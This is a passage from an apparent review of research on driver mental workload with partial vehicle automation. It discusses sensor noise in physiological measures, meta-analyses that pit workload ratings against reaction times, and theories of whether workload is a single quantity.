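Movement is the most common problem, as with the finger sensor in the Dutch motorway study. Radhakrishnan attached skin electrodes to two fingers of the driver's non-dominant hand and wrote software to detect movement and lost contact. In a British car, a screen beside the gear lever is on the driver's left, so right-handed drivers would most easily have played the arrow game with the hand that wore the electrodes. Software can remove sudden jumps in the signal, but sweating caused by using the hand looks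 like sweating caused by thinking.

Brain recordings are also noisy. Figalová and colleagues discarded about 16 per cent of theirs, including any with jumps of 50 microvolts. The difference in P3a amplitude between manual driving and Level 2 automation was 0.4 microvolts.

Errors in detecting heartbeats can hide a real effect on RMSSD. At 75 beats a minute, the intervals between beats last about 800 milliseconds, and successive intervals might typically differ by 30. If the sensor misses one beat, it records an interval of 1,600 milliseconds, which differs by 800 from the intervals before and after it. The RMSSD for that minute jumps from 30 to more than 130 milliseconds, which a researcher could mistake for deep relaxation.

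This may have happened in the takeover study. Azimi and colleagues used a wristband that detects the pulse with light, and rejected a recording only if neighbouring intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds, which one missed beat would not cause. Their average RMSSD with no task was 195 milliseconds. Lohani and colleagues, who used chest electrodes and checked every beat by eye, found baseline averages between 22 and 30 milliseconds. The lack of a reliable change in RMSSD in the takeover study is therefore weak evidence that heart rhythm stayed the same.

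Talking alters breathing, which alters heart rhythm. In the crashed-car scenario, RMSSD was higher during conversation than during the memory task. This could mean that the conversation was easier, or only that people breathe differently when they talk. Lohani and colleagues also list smoking, caffeine, medication and irregular heartbeats as factors that can distort heart measures.

Light affects both pupil size and blood-flow sensors. Pupils change far more between sunshine and a tunnel than between easy and hard mental tasks, and they also respond to where a driver looks. A supervising driver who glances more often at a dark dashboard may have wider pupils without thinking any harder. Zhao and colleagues found smaller pupils in the first ten minutes of automated driving, but they used a simulator, where lighting is easier to control than on a road. Blood-flow sensors pick up stray light.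 Azimi and colleagues measured the light reaching each sensor with its own lamps off, and excluded sensors whose readings tracked this stray light.

Anxiety about the automation can resemble mental load in skin conductance. In another simulator experiment in the thesis, short bursts of skin conductance accompanied drivers' reports of discomfort while the car drove itself, and narrow roads and strong acceleration increased that discomfort. A nervous first-time user may therefore show frequent bursts but accurately rate mental demand as low. The two measures would appear to conflict, although one reflected anxiety and the other mental demand.

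Differences between people are large compared with the effects of automation. In the study by Lohani and colleagues, baseline RMSSD was about 8 milliseconds higher in younger drivers than in older ones, while RMSSD changed by about 0.6 milliseconds between manual and automated driving. On the British motorways, the driver who gave the highest rating on the outward drive, 45, had a heart rate of 60, while the driver with the highest heart rate, 99, gave a rating of 18. Researchers usually address this by comparing each driver with their own baseline, but that does not remove a difference caused by the driving mode itself.

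### Manual driving is not a neutral baseline

In manual driving, turning the wheel, working the pedals and tensing muscles raise heart and breathing rates whether or not the driver is thinking hard. Automation removes most of that activity, so body signals tend to make automated driving look less mentally demanding than it is.

Suppose a driver's resting heart rate is 66 beats per minute, and manual driving adds 4 beats for mental load and 3 for movement, bringing it to 73.

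| With automation | Mental load adds | Movement adds | Heart rate | Apparent change in load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load is the same | 4 | 0 | 70 | fall |
| Load is higher | 7 | 0 | 73 | none |
| Load is lower | 2 | 0 | 68 | large fall |

In the first row, heart rate would be associated with a falling workload rating even though mental load had not changed. In the second, supervising is more work than driving, but heart signals don't show the difference. Flat heart signals, such as those of Lohani and colleagues, could therefore reflect either this case or equal load. The bias can also explain why breathing was the only signal that changed in Radhakrishnan's group that watched the road. Those drivers breathed faster when they drove by hand, as they would with extra muscle work.

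The bias reverses when a Level 3 driver picks up a game or a phone, because the hands are then busy in the automated condition. The same signal can therefore be biased in opposite directions in Level 2 and Level 3 studies.

Comparing two automated conditions avoids the problem of movement, since the driver's hands and feet are idle in both. In the test-track experiment, the ratings fell by almost half between Level 2 and Level 3, from 5.9 to 3.0. The P3a fell by only 0.13 microvolts, less than the standard error of the differences that Figalová and colleagues tested, and they report no significant difference between the two levels in either brain rhythm. The brain signals were therefore insensitive to the difference in workload that drivers reported.

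The staged fault complicates even this comparison. The car drifted out of its lane once in 17 minutes, which could have left drivers frustrated and dissatisfied with their performance, and frustration was higher at Level 2. Those feelings would raise the rating given at the end, but a few tense seconds would barely change a brain signal averaged over the whole drive.

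## What the pooled studies show

Most experiments on automation and workload test a few dozen drivers, too few to detect a small effect reliably. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The most recent one comparing manual with Level 2 driving appears to be Vasta and Biondi (March 2025). It found no overall difference in workload, but the average effects on ratings and reaction times were in opposite directions.

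### Putting heart rates and questionnaires on one scale

Vasta and Biondi searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies from January 2010 to May 2024. They kept studies that measured workload, gaze or side tasks in both manual and Level 2 driving, and excluded those that tested only Level 3. This left 41 studies, 19 on roads or test tracks and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The workload analysis covers 47 effects from 26 samples, 13 on the road and 13 in simulators.

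An effect here is one measure in one sample, such as heart rate among the younger drivers in a road study. Each effect is converted to a standardised mean change so that beats per minute can be combined with questionnaire points. A positive number means that manual driving appeared harder than Level 2 driving, and a negative number means the reverse. The model allows effects from the same study to resemble each other, because one study often supplied several.

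| Type of measure | Effects | Average | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | +0.039 | −0.076 to +0.154 | 0.503 |
| Ratings | 17 | +0.226 | −0.038 to +0.489 | 0.093 |
| Body and brain signals | 19 | −0.028 | −0.171 to +0.115 | 0.698 |
| Behaviour | 10 | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 | 0.019 |

The counts for the three types follow from the published test statistics and add up to 46, one short of the stated total.

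Later papers may cite only the first row. For example, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) reports only that the meta-analysis found no significant reduction in workload. But the average of +0.039 combines ratings that tend to show lower workload in automated driving with reaction times that tend to show higher workload. The results differed significantly by type of measure (p < 0.001).

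A rough check using the published intervals suggests that the difference is mainly between what drivers report and how fast they react. The averages for ratings and behaviour are 0.36 apart, with a standard error of about 0.15 (p ≈ 0.01). Ratings and body signals are 0.25 apart (p ≈ 0.10), and body signals and behaviour are 0.10 apart (p ≈ 0.26). Testing all three averages together gives p ≈ 0.04, which is much weaker evidence of a difference than the published result. The published model probably gives a smaller p-value because it assumes that two measures from the same study differ only because of their type and sampling error.

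All three averages are small by the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a medium one. If drivers' individual changes follow a bell curve, and the averages are measured in standard deviations of those changes, an average of −0.132 means that about 55 drivers in 100 react more slowly with automation and 45 react faster.

Only the behavioural average differs reliably from zero. The average for ratings is positive, which suggests a dissociation, but its interval includes zero, so the data are also consistent with the ratings being insensitive. If some of the slowing came from underload, the two measures would conflict less than their signs suggest.

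### Why ratings vary so much between studies

Studies of the same effect give different results because they test different people. The statistic Q is used to test whether the results vary more than this would explain. If every study had the same true effect, Q would on average equal the number of effects minus one.

Q, which measures how much the effects vary, was 76.9 for ratings. Chance alone would give about 16, so the true effect of automation on ratings almost certainly differs between studies. For body signals, Q was 25.0 against an expected 18, a difference that chance could explain. For behaviour, it was 2.9 against an expected 9. If the effects were independent, behavioural results this similar would occur by chance only about three times in 100.

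Workload ratings varied across the on-road studies. In Vasta and Biondi's tables, drivers rated Level 2 driving as less demanding in two of seven studies, the Dutch motorway experiment and the one by Naujoks and colleagues. They rated it as more demanding in two others, by Banks and Stanton (2016) with 32 drivers and by Kim and colleagues (2023) with eight. The other three studies found no difference. In the Banks and Stanton study, drivers rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration higher with the system on.

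Vasta and Biondi then tested whether a non-driving task could explain the variation. Five of the rating studies gave drivers such a task in both manual and automated driving, and twelve did not. With a task, ratings were higher in manual driving by 0.578 (95 per cent interval 0.308 to 0.847). Without one, the difference was only 0.059 (−0.262 to 0.381). The two averages differ significantly (p = 0.038).

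One explanation is that manual driving on an ordinary road leaves most drivers with spare capacity, so they may hardly notice when a system takes over some of the work. A side task uses up that capacity, so relief from steering matters more. Another explanation is that drivers who don't have to steer can look at a screen for longer. In either case, the same Level 2 system could lower workload ratings in an experiment with a side task and leave them unchanged in one without.

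This finding is weaker than the main results. Vasta and Biondi did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they looked for an explanation after seeing that the ratings varied. They also compared five studies with twelve others, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the drivers' experience or the traffic. A stronger test would have the same drivers rate manual and automated driving with and without the task.

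### Few drivers provided both kinds of measure

The disagreement between ratings and reactions would be most convincing if the same people had provided both, but almost none did. Only the Dutch experiment, with 16 drivers, contributes both to the averages, because the ratings from Zhang and colleagues are missing.

More studies in the tables have both ratings and body signals, but there are still only five, with 95 participants in total.

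The ratings and reactions therefore come mostly from different studies, which differ in more than the measure they used. Six of the eight studies with behavioural measures took place on the road, while ten of the 17 rating effects come from simulators. Differences in the cars, roads or drivers could explain part of the gap between the two averages.

Some drivers also seem to be counted twice. The tables list 71 people for both the road study by Lohani and colleagues and the one in which Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested four systems. Both samples consist of 25 women and 46 men, so they are very probably the same people. If the model treated the samples as separate, it gave their finding of no overall difference in reaction time too much weight and made the confidence interval too narrow. Double counting would also help explain why the behavioural results agree so closely.

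The behavioural average also depends heavily on one method, because nine of its ten effects are DRT reaction times. Only two of the eight studies found significant overall slowing: the Dutch study and the one McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues ran near Salt Lake City.

### Results missing from the averages

Vasta and Biondi could not include three non-significant results because the studies reported them in too little detail. These were the heart rates from the Dutch experiment, the ratings from Zhang and colleagues, and the ratings of strain from a road study of 33 drivers by Kraft and colleagues (2018).

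The tables also lack two more sets of ratings, from the Canadian highway test and the study of four systems, and list only reaction times for both. Vasta and Biondi say in their discussion that drivers in these studies rated the two modes similarly. If all four missing sets had effects of zero, a simple average would fall from 0.226 over 17 effects to about 0.18 over 21. The true contrast between ratings and reaction times may therefore be somewhat smaller than the published one.

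They also tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish significant results more often than non-significant ones. In the workload data, less precise studies tended to have larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.341, p < 0.001). They conclude that some non-significant results are missing, which makes a real difference in workload less likely.

The p-value makes this evidence look clearer than it is. As described, the test uses the size of each effect regardless of its direction. Imprecise studies scatter further from zero by chance alone, so their effects would look larger even if journals had published every result. The test also treats several effects from the same drivers as independent. The sets of ratings known to be missing are better evidence of bias.

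The average for body signals has a different problem, because it depends on which direction the researchers count as higher load. Vasta and Biondi describe more alpha activity and more frequent blinking as signs of higher workload, although both are also signs of drowsiness. In a simulator study by Damböck and colleagues (2013), 24 drivers rated automated driving as easier and blinked more during it. Under Vasta and Biondi's rule, the extra blinking indicates higher workload and contradicts the ratings, but as a sign of drowsiness it would fit them. If Vasta and Biondi applied these rules throughout, some effects may have cancelled out, so the average of −0.028 does not show that body signals stayed the same.

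Pooled body signals respond to a clear change in what the driver is doing. *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 studies of cars that allow the driver to disengage, as at Level 3. Non-driving tasks raised heart rate and skin conductance and lowered heart rate variability. Hand movement may account for some of this, but the results show that these signals can register a change despite their noise when researchers combine enough studies.

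### What earlier reviews found

The ratings had looked much clearer eleven years earlier. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled 32 studies that used the NASA-TLX or the Rating Scale Mental Effort. Average ratings out of 100 were 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control and 22.7 for what it called highly automated driving. All fifteen studies that compared manual with highly automated driving found lower ratings for the automated drive.

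"Highly automated" covered any system that controlled both steering and speed, including systems that the driver had to supervise, as at Level 2, and systems that let the driver do something else. People with nothing to supervise should find the drive easier, so the 2014 average is not an estimate for Level 2 alone.

The evidence also came almost entirely from simulators. Only three of the 32 studies used real vehicles, and only one of those involved highly automated driving. In that study, 11 people drove military trucks while watching the road on screens, and their average rating fell from 51 to 40.

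Six of the fifteen comparisons come from simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, in which drivers also compared figures on a display whenever they had time. In those six, the average rating fell from about 61 in manual driving to 15 with automation. In the other nine, it fell from about 38 to 28. The very large drop in the 2014 review therefore comes mostly from experiments with a side task, which is also the condition in which Vasta and Biondi found a difference in ratings.

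Results from other measures were already less clear in 2014. In all nine studies, drivers completed more tasks on an in-car display with high automation than when driving manually, on average 261 per cent of the manual number. But this partly reflects the freedom to look away from the road. In a simulator experiment with 49 drivers, performance on a spoken guessing game that left the eyes free did not differ significantly between driving modes.

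Heart rate usually fell with automation, but in some experiments the manual drive always came first, when people were least used to the experiment. De Winter and colleagues called the heart rate evidence "rather frail".

In a later review of 45 studies found in a March 2021 search, Shahini and Zahabi (2022) similarly reported that drivers rated their workload higher in manual driving than in either partially or highly automated driving.

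### Roads, simulators and where drivers look

Vasta and Biondi give two reasons why their result differs from that of the 2014 review. They included only Level 2 systems, and many of their road studies were published after that review. Drivers rated Level 2 driving as easier in only two of the seven road studies, so the ratings were no longer unanimous.

However, driving on a real road may not be the main reason. Of the ten simulator effects in the tables, four also favoured automation, one favoured manual driving and five showed no difference, so the simulator ratings are no longer unanimous either. Across all workload measures, road and simulator studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.277). But that test combines ratings with reaction times, which tend to show opposite effects, so the ratings alone could still differ between road and simulator studies.

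Drivers in simulators can still report lower workload with partial automation, but the drop may be smaller than in 2014. In *Mind the road*, a simulator experiment not in the meta-analysis, 28 people gave average raw TLX ratings of 8.16 out of 20 for manual driving and 6.98 for partially automated driving (p = 0.012). The drop is about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of about 25 points in the fifteen earlier comparisons.

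Automation had a larger average effect on where drivers looked than on any measure of workload. Across 37 effects from 17 samples, Vasta and Biondi found that drivers with Level 2 automation looked more at things unrelated to driving and less at the road and mirrors. The average effect was −0.513 (95 per cent interval −0.733 to −0.294), where a negative number means more looking away with automation.

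Some of those glances may be part of supervising, because the driver has to check the instrument panel to see what the system is doing. The change for the panel was −0.655, but glances to other places off the road also increased (−0.395), and glances at the road and mirrors fell (−0.620). The test for publication bias in the gaze data was not significant (p = 0.398), nor was the difference between road and simulator studies (p = 0.129).

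Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising bores drivers, who then look for stimulation to bring their workload back up. This explanation requires workload to fall first. Their workload average shows no fall, though it might not if drivers had already compensated by looking around. A simpler explanation is that automated steering lets drivers look away for longer, whether or not the drive is boring. De Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that people steering by hand must look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds, and automated steering removes that limit.

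The setting did matter for how often drivers took up other tasks. In simulators they did so much more with automation than without it (−0.756), while on the road the difference was small and not significant (−0.109, p = 0.237). The simulator figure comes from only three samples, whose results varied widely. Most road studies had a researcher watching the driver or restricted phone use, so drivers may have had less chance to do other things than they would alone in their own cars.

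## Whether workload is a single quantity

In the pooled studies, ratings and reaction times tend to move in opposite directions. Neither measure has to be faulty for this to happen, since they may measure different things. The argument for this is that each measure responds dependably to changes in demand, yet the measures correlate only weakly with one another. Dependable measures of a single quantity should correlate strongly, so on this argument no single quantity drives them all.

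### Dependable measures that barely correlate

The main laboratory evidence comes from *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015). In the study, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios, watching for threats, changes, or both at once. The researchers recorded brain rhythms, heartbeat, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

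Individual measures were reliable, and several responded to differences between scenarios, but not all to the same ones. How long people's eyes rested on one spot and an index computed from brain rhythms both distinguished doing two tasks from doing one. Several other measures distinguished the two single tasks from each other but were worse at separating one task from two.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why measures rise and fall together. They found no general workload factor. An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), reported several factors, each confined to a single response system. The analysis of how much each person changed between low and high load was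 a partial exception. In it, heart rate variability and oxygen at the front of the brain formed a common factor, which the team interpreted as effort.

Matthews and colleagues (2019) compared four simulations, including control of a nuclear power plant and of unmanned vehicles. Harder tasks raised workload ratings in all four, but physiological responses differed between simulations. Heart rate variability rose with demand in some cases and fell in others.

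In *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reanalysed their earlier on-road study of 71 drivers. Each drove four Level 2 cars on separate visits, for at least 18 minutes with automation and 18 by hand. The table gives the reliability of each measure across the four visits.

| Measure | Reliability, automated | Reliability, manual |
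|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| RMSSD | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Alpha activity | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| DRT reaction time | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| DRT hit rate | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Lohani and colleagues found that a single factor common to five objective measures accounted for only about 36 per cent of the variation in their combined score under automation, and 34 per cent in manual driving. Allowing several factors raised these figures to 67 and 73 per cent, and they conclude that cognitive demand has several dimensions. However, two of the measures come from the same heart recording and two from the same button, so the extra factors may largely reflect shared equipment. The study also collected no workload ratings, so it can show only whether the objective measures agree with each other.

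### Whether noise could hide a single quantity

The next table applies the attenuation formula to the drivers' correlations under automation, using the reliabilities above. The second column gives the sign the correlation should have if both measures reflect a single workload.

| Pair of measures | Expected sign | Between drivers | Between drivers, corrected for noise | Within drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
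| Heart rate, reaction time | + | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Heart rate, hit rate | − | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Heart rate, alpha | − | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| RMSSD, reaction time | − | −0.21 | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| RMSSD, hit rate | + | +0.38 | +0.57 | −0.04 |
| RMSSD, alpha | + | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Alpha, reaction time | − | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.19 |
| Alpha, hit rate | + | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.17 |
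| Heart rate, RMSSD | − | −0.40 | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Reaction time, hit rate | − | −0.63 | −0.96 | −0.33 |

Random noise alone cannot explain these results. If heart rate and reaction time measured the same load and differed only through noise, they would correlate at about +0.74 between drivers, but the observed correlation is −0.04. With 71 people, the true correlation before correcting for noise could plausibly be as high as +0.20, and the correction would raise that to only about +0.26. Even this correction is too large if the correlations between drivers use each person's average over four drives, because the reliabilities are for a single drive and the averages contain less noise.

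Correcting for noise never changes a correlation's sign, and only two of the eight pairs that combine different instruments have the expected sign across drivers. Both involve RMSSD. Age could explain both correlations without any difference in load, because the drivers were between 21 and 64, and RMSSD and reaction speed usually decline with age.

Drivers tended to press the button later on visits when they had more alpha activity than usual, normally a sign of relaxation or inattention. This is the pattern expected if slow reactions indicate too little load rather than too much. The correlation is only 0.19, however, and accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reaction time.

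### Other reasons for weak correlations

A measure can be reliable without being a reliable measure of workload. Someone with a resting heart rate of 55 will have a low heart rate on every visit because of fitness or age, and alpha activity also differs greatly between people at rest. Stable differences like these raise reliability coefficients. Since Lohani and colleagues had earlier found no difference in these measures between manual and automated driving, high coefficients mainly show that drivers remain different from one another. They do not establish the first premise, that the measures respond to changes in demand.

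Comparing drivers only with themselves removes these stable differences, but measures of load can then change together only if load changes between visits. It may hardly have changed, because all four automated drives were on similar motorways and earlier analyses had found no effect of the car on any measure of demand.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose two measures each reflect the same load plus an unrelated influence, such as warmth or coffee, that has a standard deviation of 10 points.

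| Standard deviation of load | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.08 |

The measures are equally good in each row, and only the range of load differs. Naeem gave the same explanation for the strong correlation in the crowded classrooms. The weak correlations within the 71 drivers are therefore compatible with workload being a single quantity that hardly varied. The ground-vehicle experiment is better evidence against a single quantity, because its researchers varied the demand.

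People also vary widely in which physiological measure responds most to a harder task, as Matthews and colleagues note. Suppose one driver's heart rate rises by 10 beats a minute under load while the sweat response stays flat, and another driver shows the reverse. Both are working harder, and both measures rise on average, but the two responses are perfectly negatively correlated across the drivers. Such differences would make correlations between people low even if workload were a single quantity.

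These objections weaken the second premise, but they do not explain the Dutch motorway result. A narrow range or a mixture of bodily responses can shrink a correlation, but neither makes average ratings fall while average reaction times rise. Explaining that requires knowing what each measure responds to.

### Several supplies instead of one

Multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, replaces Kahneman's single supply of capacity with several partly separate ones. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, a report for NASA, distinguish the supplies in three ways:

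- by stage: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out a response;
- by channel: seeing or hearing for input, hands or speech for output;
- by type of information: spatial or verbal.

Two tasks interfere with each other when they draw on the same mental resource, and spare capacity in one resource cannot make up for a shortage in another. Steering while reading a text message is harder than steering while listening to the radio, partly because steering and reading both need the eyes. Workload therefore becomes a list of numbers, one for each resource, but a driver asked for a rating has to combine them into one.

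In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Yeh and Wickens (1988) argued that performance and workload ratings depend on partly different factors. In their account, performance depends on how many mental resources a person invests, how efficiently those resources are used, and how much the tasks compete for the same ones. The feeling of workload grows with the total resources invested and with the demands on working memory, which holds the information a person is using at that moment. They reasoned that people can report only what passes through working memory, so automatic processes go unnoticed.

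The 1984 report turns the theory into predictions. Only the comparison within a row matters, since the numbers are rankings and not measurements.

| Change to the task | Loss of performance | Rise in rating |
|---|---|---|
| One task becomes harder | 4 | 3 |
| It becomes harder to perceive or think through | 2 | 2 |
| It becomes harder to carry out | 2 | 1 |
| A second task is added | 3 | 4 |
| The second task uses the same supplies | 2 | 2 |
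| The second task uses different supplies | 1 | 2 |
| The person is more motivated | −1 | +1 |

Earlier experiments suggested that people rate two easy tasks done together as harder than one hard task, even though they perform better on the two easy ones. Coordinating two tasks takes thought even when they hardly interfere with each other.

Yeh and Wickens tested the theory in three experiments that combined tracking a moving target with a memory task, in which people judged whether an item belonged to a set they had memorised. As predicted, workload ratings depended strongly on the number of simultaneous tasks and the number of separate elements on the display, and were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. Extra effort improved performance and raised ratings. Contrary to prediction, the demands of carrying out a response affected ratings as much as the demands of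 perceiving and thinking.

### What the theory predicts for a supervising driver

A person driving by hand watches the road, judges what to do, and steers and brakes. Level 2 automation takes over the steering and braking, but the driver still has to watch, judge, and check the car's choices. The driver feels one fewer task, so self-reported workload should fall. But pressing the DRT button still requires noticing a tone and deciding to respond, which compete with judging and checking.

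Suppose manual driving uses 40 units of a driver's capacity for perceiving and thinking and 30 units of the capacity for responding. Automation cuts responding to 5 but raises perceiving and thinking to 50, because the driver now also monitors the car. If the driver's workload rating follows the total, it falls from 70 to 55. If the speed of the button press depends mainly on perceiving and thinking, the press gets slower. The two measures then move in opposite directions even though both are accurate.

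Under the original theory, the work of responding should count for little in ratings, so removing it would barely lower them. But in the experiments it counted as much as thinking did, which makes a clear drop in ratings more likely. The physical-demand scale of the NASA-TLX would also push ratings down.

The theory also limits what can explain slower reactions under automation. Steering and pressing a button both use the hands, so automating the steering should, if anything, speed up the press. The slowing must then come from perceiving, deciding, or a general loss of alertness. A researcher could test this by replacing the button with a spoken answer, which would not compete with steering. Manual driving should then look less demanding than it does with a button, and automation should appear to slow responses even more.

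The Dutch data only partly fit the prediction. Owners' ratings fell sharply and their reactions slowed a little, as the theory predicts. Novices' reactions slowed more, but their ratings hardly fell. Perhaps novices experienced watching the car as a new task in place of steering, whereas owners no longer noticed it. This is plausible, but Stapel and colleagues did not ask drivers how many tasks they felt they were doing, and almost any result could be explained by counting tasks differently for each group after the fact. Yeh and Wickens also developed their theory for performance on the tasks themselves, so applying it to an added button task extends the theory.

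### Several responses to one kind of load

Even during a purely mental task, the body's responses do not all rise or fall together. Nilsson and colleagues analysed data from 63 men aged 35 to 51 who drove in a moving simulator. In some stretches, the drivers listened to a series of digits and pressed a button when a digit matched the one before it or, in a harder version, the one two places back. The researchers recorded nine physiological measures while drivers met each of three traffic situations four times.

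The memory task raised heart rate, breathing rate, skin conductance, pupil size and blink rate, and lowered RMSSD. The harder version had a larger effect on most of these measures. The rise in heart rate during the task shrank from one repetition to the next, while the effects on pupil size and RMSSD persisted. These persistent effects are evidence against concluding from heart rate alone that the task was becoming easier or that drivers were trying less.

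As drivers approached a hidden exit or an intersection, their pupils widened and they blinked less. The memory task also widened their pupils but made them blink more. A fall in blink rate can therefore accompany a rise in visual demand or the end of a mental one, and supervising a car involves both kinds of demand.

Nilsson and colleagues recommend interpreting several measures together, under several conditions, instead of using any one to gauge load. Their data show that mental load has components that can change separately. The data don't rule out a common component, since six of the nine measures responded to the memory task. The analysis covers only physiological measures, so it doesn't show how ratings would have changed. The researchers recruited similar drivers to reduce differences between people, so responses in the general public are probably more varied.

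### Whether there is anything to measure

In 2014, Joost de Winter, who led that year's review of ratings, made the more radical argument that workload need not exist as a quantity at all. Matthews and colleagues, including de Winter, later explained that on this view a NASA-TLX score is defined by how people fill in the form and how the researcher processes the answers. The score can still be useful if it predicts something that matters, just as a quality-of-life questionnaire might predict suicide risk even if health, friendships and job satisfaction do not add up to one underlying quantity.

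Researchers define workload in different ways, which gives some support to the view that it is not a single quantity. Hart and Staveland defined it as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance, and Wickens and colleagues as the relation between the resources a task requires and those a person can supply. Only the second definition, which treats workload as a share of capacity, implies a natural upper limit. The NASA-TLX comes from the first definition and the DRT fits the second, so researchers have little reason to expect their results to match exactly.

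De Winter was also concerned that researchers choose the NASA-TLX mainly because others have used it, to the point where "workload" is becoming another name for its score. de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, agree that researchers copy each other's choice of scale. They also accept that workload has no physical unit and that researchers can assess it only indirectly, much as an IQ test measures IQ and not intelligence itself. But they object to letting a questionnaire stand for workload, for several reasons:

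- People can protect their performance by trying harder without being aware of it, so a rating may miss the extra effort.
- One rating given afterwards cannot show how workload varied during the task.
- Ratings have no absolute reference point, so without other measures they support only comparisons within the same people.
- In some cultures it may be harder to admit that a task took great effort.

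De Waard and Lewis-Evans therefore recommend measuring performance, ratings and, if possible, physiology. They add that these measures need not correlate, because otherwise one of them would be enough. In their view, a dissociation between them can show what strategy a person used and whether they had to work hard to keep performance up.

De Winter and Eisma renewed the criticism of the field in 2024. A 2025 reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future*, accuses them of cherry-picking and defends the validity of the field's concepts.

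If de Winter is right, the Dutch result is not contradictory, because the rating and the reaction time come from different procedures and need not agree. But by his standard of usefulness, it matters which of the two better predicts whether a driver will notice a hazard in time, and Stapel and colleagues did not test that.

De Waard and Lewis-Evans have the stronger case about method, since a questionnaire alone would have missed the slower reactions. But their claim that measures need not correlate creates a problem, because if any combination of results is acceptable, no result can show that a measure is failing. A dissociation is informative only when researchers have said beforehand what each measure should respond to. Yeh and Wickens did this, and one of their predictions turned out to be wrong.

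## What a workload rating reflects besides mental load

A lower workload rating is accurate if a supervising driver feels they have one fewer task. But a rating can also fall for reasons that have little to do with mental load. The NASA-TLX covers physical activity as well as thinking, and drivers usually fill it in after the drive, without being told what an easy drive should score. Liking or distrusting the car may also influence their ratings. These factors would affect ratings in different ways, so researchers can test them separately.

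### Physical demand

Automation removes most of the steering and pedal work, so the physical-demand scale of the NASA-TLX should fall even if supervising takes more thought than driving. The raw TLX gives physical demand the same weight as mental demand in the overall score.

| Scale | Manual | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 10 | −30 |
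| Temporal demand | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Performance | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Effort | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Frustration | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Raw TLX (average) | 36.7 | 29.2 | −7.5 |

This driver finds supervising mentally harder, yet the overall score falls by 7.5 points, 5 of them because physical demand is lower. With the original weighting step, the score would fall only from 41.3 to 39.0 if the driver gave mental demand a weight of 5, effort 4, performance 3, temporal demand 2, frustration 1 and physical demand 0.

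Similarly, on the German test track, physical demand fell from manual driving to Level 2 while mental demand rose slightly. The raw TLX still rose by 0.5 points out of 20 because frustration also rose. The average of the five scales other than physical demand rose by about 0.9.

*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024; first published 2022) compared separate groups of manual and automated drivers in a simulator for 40 minutes. The only difference in ratings that Vasta and Biondi list is that manual drivers reported more physical demand, so that scale can respond to automation when the others do not. The overall scores did not differ, but a difference was unlikely to show with only 26 people. If physical demand alone fell by 30 points, the raw TLX score would fall by 5. With 13 drivers in each group and a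 standard deviation of 17 points, as among the Dutch novices on the busy road, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points.

Physical demand can therefore explain small drops in the raw TLX. A 14-point fall on one scale is enough to produce the Dutch novices' average fall of 2.3 points. Physical demand cannot fully explain the owners' ratings. Their score on the busy road fell by 24 points, or 144 points across the six scales, and the physical scale can fall by at most 100. The effort scale also covers physical work, but even if both scales had fallen by 50 points, the average would have dropped by less than 17. Other scales must have fallen too, and Stapel and colleagues report that drivers did not rate automated driving as more mentally demanding.

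Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about mental demand alone. In their 2017 simulator experiment, Solís-Marcos and colleagues asked only "How mentally demanding was the task?", and drivers still gave lower answers for partially automated driving. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which drivers' NASA-TLX scores were highest in manual driving, lower with partial automation and lowest with high automation. Changes in pupil size correlated positively with the scores. Pupil size has little to do with the physical effort of steering, so the correlation suggests that the scores partly reflected mental load. However, all of Chen's drivers did an extra task, the condition in which ratings have most clearly been lower with automation.

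Researchers who have already used the full questionnaire can run the same check without collecting new data, by publishing the scores for each of the six scales in each driving mode. If the overall rating no longer falls once physical demand is left out, the original fall is not evidence of lower mental load.

### One rating for a whole drive

McWilliams and Ward point out that ratings given after a drive cannot show how a driver's state fluctuated. These ratings also depend on how well the driver remembers the drive. For example, if supervising is easy for nine minutes, at 20 on some scale of load, and hard for one, at 80, the true average is 26. A driver who remembers mainly the hard minute might answer 50, and one who remembers only the easy minutes might answer 20.

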